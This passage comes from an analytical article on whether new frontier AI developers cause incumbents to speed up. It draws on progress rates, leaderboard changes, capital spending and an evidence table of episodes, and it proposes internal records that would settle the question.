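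The timing doesn't match the arrival of any particular entrant. Anthropic was three years old by then, xAI had existed for a year but was not yet at the frontier, and DeepSeek released R1 nine months later. Inflection had left the frontier a month before. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which gave every developer a new way to improve its systems at about the same time. Companies were also buying more chips and using AI to write more of their code.

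Progress has been steady since then. Epoch AI's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. If each additional developer made the others noticeably faster, the rate should have risen in 2025, when xAI and DeepSeek came close to the frontier. Something else may have slowed the industry at the same time and hidden their effect, but the data can be explained without it.

Adding developers also raises the best score slightly even if existing developers don't react. Suppose each developer releases a model every six months and the technology improves by 15 points a year. With one developer, the best available model is three months old on average. With three developers that space their launches evenly, it is one month old, which raises the best score by 2.5 points. A fourth developer adds another 0.3 points. Each gain happens once, and the score then goes back to rising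 at 15 points a year.

Changes of lead are no better as evidence that developers respond to rivals, because staggered release schedules alone can produce them. GPT-4 topped Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, for most of a year after its release. In 2024 the top place changed hands at least six times, mostly between OpenAI and Google. That suggests a closer race, but if three developers each released a new leading model every six months, at staggered times, the lead would change six times a year even if they ignored each other, and eight times with four developers.

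Capital spending has grown fastest of all. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Rivalry may explain some of this, since none of the four wants to run short of chips. But Google and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic, and Microsoft rents it to OpenAI, so an entrant can raise incumbents' spending just by becoming a customer.

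### How much each episode proves

The table separates what incumbents did from how confidently one can attribute it to the rival.

| Episode | What incumbents did | What else could explain it | Evidence that the rival caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI made no visible change | Its plans were private | Weak |
| Rumours of Claude, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT about three and a half months early | It wanted users' feedback before GPT-4 | Fairly strong for the release date; none for research |
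| ChatGPT, 2022 | Google moved staff, sped up reviews and launched Bard | Microsoft's investment; a chatbot already in development | Strong for staff and reviews; moderate for the launch date |
| xAI, 2023 | Little at first; reported worry at OpenAI once xAI had chips | Everyone wanted more chips | Weak |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | OpenAI cut prices and promised earlier releases | Falling prices; a launch already scheduled | Moderate for prices; weak for speed |
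| Companies leaving the frontier, 2024–25 | Inflection, Adept, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI stopped building leading models | The rising cost of training | Weak, except perhaps for 01.AI |
| Gemini 3, 2025 (existing rival) | OpenAI moved resources to ChatGPT and postponed advertising | GPT-5.2 was already in development | Strong for resources; weak for the launch date |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Google kept releasing models; OpenAI and Anthropic each paused | Google's earlier plans; each company's own incidents | Weak in either direction |

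The entries with stronger evidence all concern things a company can change within weeks, such as a release date, a price or the assignment of staff. No episode gives good evidence that an entrant changed how fast an incumbent's research advanced over a year or more. That could be because no such change happened, or because nobody outside the companies has the records that would show it.

### Records that would separate reaction from common causes

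The most useful record would be each developer's internal release schedule as it stood just before a rival's announcement. Launches usually slip, so the right comparison is between the delay after the announcement and the developer's usual delay. If a company normally launches 30 days late but launches only 10 days late after a rival's news, it has launched 20 days earlier than its usual delay would predict, even though it missed its target. Public release dates alone can't show this.

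Monthly figures on how each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers would show whether a code red speeds up research or only moves people between products. Records of how many days each model spends in testing, and how many people test it, would show whether an earlier launch meant less safety testing. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records, but Mowshowitz says that OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet given evaluators the full access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

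Such records would help most around an event that affects one developer and not the others. Anthropic's delay, which began in November, is close to such an event. The public learned of it on 30 November, so any earlier change in a rival's research was probably not a response, unless word had leaked. A change that started in December and was larger at the companies closest to Anthropic would be much better evidence of a response. Any effect on release dates will take longer to appear. According to Yahoo Finance, cited by UA.News, if the delay lasts beyond January, its effects might not appear until the second half of 2027.
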